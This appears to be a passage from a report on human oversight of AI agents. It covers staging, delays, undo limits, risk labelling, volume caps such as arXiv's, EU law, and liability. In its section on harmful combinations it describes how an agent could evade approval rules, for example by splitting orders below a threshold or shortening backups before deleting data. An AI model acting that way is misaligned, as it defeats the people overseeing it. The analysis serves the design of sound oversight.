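Staging copies keep an agent's work away from the real system until someone releases it. A pull request does this for code, and a drafts folder does it for email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-risk, irreversible or expensive, and simply notifying the user when an agent saves a draft. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests by morning. Someone still has to review the release, and problems can go unnoticed if the staging copy differs from the real system.

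Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. A company could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted records in a recoverable folder for 30 days. Delays slow the work, and the retained records take up storage and may include personal data that the company should have erased. A delay helps only if a person or an automated reviewer checks the action before time runs out.

Some actions have no exact undo but allow a compensating action, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out a recovery sequence for the approver to inspect before an action runs. A recovery sequence cannot reverse the disclosure of confidential data once someone has read it.

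Rolling back an agent is much easier than rolling back its effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. They judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

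Saving copies of files may also do little to reduce approvals. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of the runs without attacks, copying private files before the agent changed them would have cut approvals from 1,904 to 1,903, because only one was for a file change that qualified. An undo is also useful only if someone notices the mistake, which participants in the coding study often failed to do.

### Wrong labels and harmful combinations

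Requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tool makers' descriptions. The labels differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of these the difference determined whether an action needed approval. Neither set is known to be correct. When one of the researchers rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the researchers' original labels.

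The right label can also depend on where the action takes place. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered it from an editor with formatting.

Even small error rates matter when irreversible actions are rare. Suppose 8,000 of a million actions are irreversible, and a program correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 7,200 irreversible actions and 9,920 others. The program would cut their workload 58-fold, compared with 125-fold if it made no errors, and 800 irreversible actions would run without approval.

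Individually acceptable actions can also add up to serious harm. If only purchases of €50,000 or more need approval, an agent could place ten orders of €49,000 each without asking anyone. An agent could shorten how long a company keeps its backups, which is easy to reverse at first, and then delete a database table. The deletion would look reversible, but it would become permanent once the last backup containing the table expired.

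*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review isn't a meaningful control if the reviewer sees the wrong evidence or sees it only after the consequential change has been made. For example, someone asked to approve a deletion would need to know about an earlier change to the backups, so the software has to keep track of earlier steps.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule for preventing data leaks, once an agent has read data, any later action that could send data out needs approval unless the user has already approved the destination. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify it, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Across the 1,209 runs without attacks, it needed only nine more approvals than the simpler rule. But all 11 additional catches came from treating visits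 to web pages as a possible way to leak data, and the runs used a single model.

Similar rules could add up an agent's spending or count the records it has deleted, and require approval when the total passes a limit. Reviewers would still need to sample the actions that run without approval, to find irreversible ones that the program mislabelled and combinations that no rule covers.

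## Limiting volume to what can be reviewed

Automated review, sampling and plan review are ways to check however many actions agents take. An organisation can instead limit that number to what its reviewers can check. It can set a cap, or charge for each action so that low-value ones are not worth running. A law that makes deployers pay for the harm their agents cause can have the same effect as a charge.

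### What caps and charges do to coverage

In the capacity constraint, V × L ≤ C, caps and charges limit V, the number of items that need review. The table shows their effect on the earlier team of ten, whose company's demand for agent actions triples every year while review capacity grows by 20%. In this example, 400 employees use agents in year one, and that number doubles each year. An action still costs 8.8 cents to run, so demand grows for reasons other than price. The elasticity is 0.5.

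| Limit | Year 1: actions per day (coverage) | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 (36%) | 18,000 (14%) | 54,000 (6%) |
| 10 actions a day per user | 4,000 (54%) | 8,000 (32%) | 16,000 (19%) |
| 50-cent charge per action | 2,321 (93%) | 6,963 (37%) | 20,890 (15%) |
| Cap on the total, set at review capacity | 2,160 (100%) | 2,592 (100%) | 3,110 (100%) |

The per-user cap slows growth, but volume still rises with the number of users. The charge cuts volume by 61% at once, but coverage then falls as fast as it would have without the charge. To hold volume steady by price alone, the company would have to raise the full price of an action ninefold every year, from 59 cents to $5.29 and then to about $48.

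Charges work better against growth that comes from cheaper inference. With a fixed 50-cent charge, like the 50-cent human check in the earlier example, a tenfold fall in inference prices would increase actions by only about 7%. A percentage tax on AI spending wouldn't limit growth this way, because the tax would shrink along with the price.

The company could also use the charge to pay reviewers. At $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2, so 50 cents per action would pay for checking one action in four. The share of actions reviewed would then stay at 25% or more however fast volume grew, as long as the company could find enough reviewers.

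Only the cap on the total keeps coverage at 100%, and like compulsory approval, it does so by blocking most of the actions the company wants. Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours, for example at 100 a week, rather than the number of items. If items are harder than expected, reviewers then finish fewer that week instead of rushing. The backlog can still grow unless the institution also limits what it admits.

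### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's notice of its new policy, submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that last month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, people could write papers only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who were far above the usual rate.

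On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total was 4% higher than in September, and the daily average was 1% higher.

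A cap on each user limits the total only if the number of users stays fixed and many of them would otherwise exceed the cap. Suppose 25,000 people submit one paper each in a month, 4,000 submit two and 1,000 submit eight, which makes 41,000 papers. A cap of two affects only the last group and cuts the total to 35,000. If each group then grows by 20%, the total rises to 42,000, higher than before the cap. Even with that cap, 21,076 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach arXiv's actual October total.

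Co-authors can also post more papers by taking turns submitting them. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects large collaborations to do this. Five colleagues who write everything together could still post ten papers a month.

The record doesn't prove that the cap failed. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. If the cap mainly stopped those authors, the moderators' workload could have fallen even though the number of papers rose. A monthly total can't show whether that happened, and one month is very little evidence. But the total shows no sign of a slowdown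 either, since growth at the average rate of the previous two years would have brought about 41,500 submissions in October.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on the moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. A researcher who uses AI carefully and has three good papers ready must hold one back, because the cap treats them the same as someone flooding the site. Any limit that ignores content has this drawback. Naito defends such limits, arguing that the right to submit doesn't include a right to immediate processing, and that accepting every submission without enough reviewers gives everyone a worse review.

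### Limits that don't judge content

People also respond to a cap by putting more into each item. Some evidence comes from patent offices, which charge for certain features of an application. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced new fees for applications with many claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. According to research cited by Naito, applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but in effect not for length.

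A company that capped tool calls could have the same problem. An agent might write one script that sends 50 emails instead of making 50 separate calls. The number of actions would fall, but each would take longer to review, and V × L might not fall.

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* design therefore combines a limit per verified person and a cap on reviewers' hours with a score for how much work each submission is likely to cause:

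S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count, such as the number of claims, pages or references, divided by the median for past submissions in the field. The weights w would come from records of how long reviews took. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. Features below the median don't lower the score, so a short text can't make up for a huge number of claims. A program can compute the score without judging the submission's quality, a judgement that would either take up reviewers' time or depend on error-prone AI.

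Submitters who exceed their allowance or the score's threshold would have to wait. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that checks their identity, and the wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. A score eight times the threshold would mean a 16-hour wait for a single submission. Naito chose waiting over a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people.

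Naito concedes that rich companies could still hire people to wait, and the wait would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. It would also deter only low-value submissions. If a submission at twice the threshold is worth 333 hours of the waiting person's wages, the base wait would have to rise from two hours to more than 166 to deter it. Naito presents the waiting scheme only as proof that the requirements can be met together, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

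In Naito's simulations, adding the limit and the score delayed the median overload from year five to year eight. Most of that gain disappears if submitters learn to beat the score within about six years, and Naito accepts that AI might let them do it in one or two. The limit per person is more robust, and it kept the workload within capacity for the full 30 years when the review time per item didn't grow. These results depend on assumed ranges, and the simulated limit keeps total volume from more than doubling, which arXiv's limit doesn't guarantee.

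### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, effectively while the systems are in use. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as a requirement that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does.

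Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no maximum number of actions per overseer. Naito notes that rules of this kind specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with volume. A company could therefore give one person the power to stop a system that takes a million actions a day, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

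An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Should people have to approve every action?

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of agent use that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The testers in the later experiment approved 86% of the planted commands, which supports this argument. Anthropic also sells agents, so it would lose business if such a rule slowed them down.

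Naito argues that without a binding limit on what reaches reviewers, their oversight becomes nominal. Anthropic's position and Naito's both imply that a person who approves an endless stream of requests provides little safety. Anthropic's remedy is to hand most of the checks to an automated reviewer, while Naito would reduce the volume until people can review it properly. Naito objects that where a person is accountable, someone still has to verify the automated reviewer.

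The growth example shows what is at stake. In year three, the company wants 54,000 actions a day, 1% of them harmful.

| Response in year 3 | Actions per day | Harmful actions missed | Missed per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer misses 17% | 54,000 | 92 | 1.7 |
| Total capped, people miss 20% | 3,110 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Total capped, people miss 86% | 3,110 | 27 | 8.6 |

The cap lets through far fewer harmful actions in total, but only because agents do far less. Per action, human review is slightly worse than the automated reviewer even when the people are attentive, and five times worse if they perform like the testers. Capping volume makes the most sense where a fixed number of failures is intolerable, as Naito says of fields such as patents and medical research. For routine programming, the company would give up more than 50,000 actions a day to avoid 65 to 86 harmful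 ones, many of which it could probably undo.

Naito's argument also applies only where anyone can submit work. It excludes AI-assisted diagnosis in a hospital with a fixed staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload. A company that runs its own agents can similarly set them a budget. An open-source project that accepts pull requests from strangers is more like a patent office, where anyone can apply.

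Mitchell and colleagues want agents to ask for approval before consequential steps, rather than before every step, and to present related actions as a batch. They do not propose a cap on volume. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The software company that ordered a doubling of pull requests had set such a target.

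Many of these measures take reviewer time. Writing down a view first makes each review longer, and a ten-minute break every hour removes a sixth of the team's capacity. The break is still worthwhile if it raises the detection rate by more than a fifth, for example from 14% to 17%. Otherwise the team catches less harm than before, unless fewer requests reach it. The proposals draw on decades of research into automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. It also warns that tracking how reviewers work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

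### Making deployers pay for harm

Catalini and colleagues think it is futile for governments to try to slow automation, because firms and countries have too much to gain from it. They would instead make deployers pay for the harm their agents cause, which can also reduce the number of actions agents take. In the earlier example of external harm, an action worth 20 cents caused $1 of expected harm. A deployer who had to pay for all of that harm would not run the action.

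For more valuable actions, liability can make a check worth buying. Suppose the action is worth $1 and costs 1 cent to run, with the same 0.1% chance of $1,000 of harm. A check costs 50 cents and catches 80% of the harm. The deployer's decision depends on how much of the remaining harm it ends up paying for:

| Share of harm the deployer pays for | Net value, unchecked | Net value, checked | Deployer's choice |
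|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 cent | +29 cents | Check |
| 75% | +24 cents | +34 cents | Check |
| 50% | +49 cents | +39 cents | Run unchecked |
| 10% | +89 cents | +47 cents | Run unchecked |

Even a law that makes the deployer liable for all the harm has little effect if victims can't trace the harm to the deployer. If an agent leaks customers' records and criminals use them a year later, a victim who gave the same details to dozens of companies may not know which one leaked them. When victims can prove their case only half the time, the deployer expects to pay for half the harm and skips the check. Courts could double the damages to make up for this, but if victims can trace only one harm in 100, the damages would have to be 100 times the harm, which is more than many companies could pay. Liability also gives deployers a reason to keep poor logs, because good logs help victims prove their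 case.

Compulsory insurance would help with losses that are too large for a company to pay. But a company that pays a flat premium has less reason to check its agents, because the insurer bears the loss, so the premium has to depend on how well the company reviews its agents' actions. In the example, an insurer that adds 20% to the expected loss would charge $1.20 for each unchecked action and 24 cents for each checked one. Checking an action would save the company 96 cents in premiums, which is more than the check costs, so the company would pay for it.

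To set such premiums, insurers need to know how often agents cause harm and how much of it review prevents. Catalini and colleagues therefore want regulators to first require standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. An insurer could also plant harmful requests and base the premium on how many the reviewers catch. If it only counted approvals, a company whose staff approve everything unread would qualify for the lower premium.

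Catalini and colleagues also suggest requiring agents above a certain level of autonomy to carry financial guarantees proportional to their scale and potential harm. A guarantee that grows with the number of actions would act partly as a charge on volume. But they warn that private insurers may not be able to cover the wider effects of the most advanced systems. An insurer can spread the cost of separate accidents across many customers, but not the cost of one fault that makes thousands of companies' agents fail on the same day.
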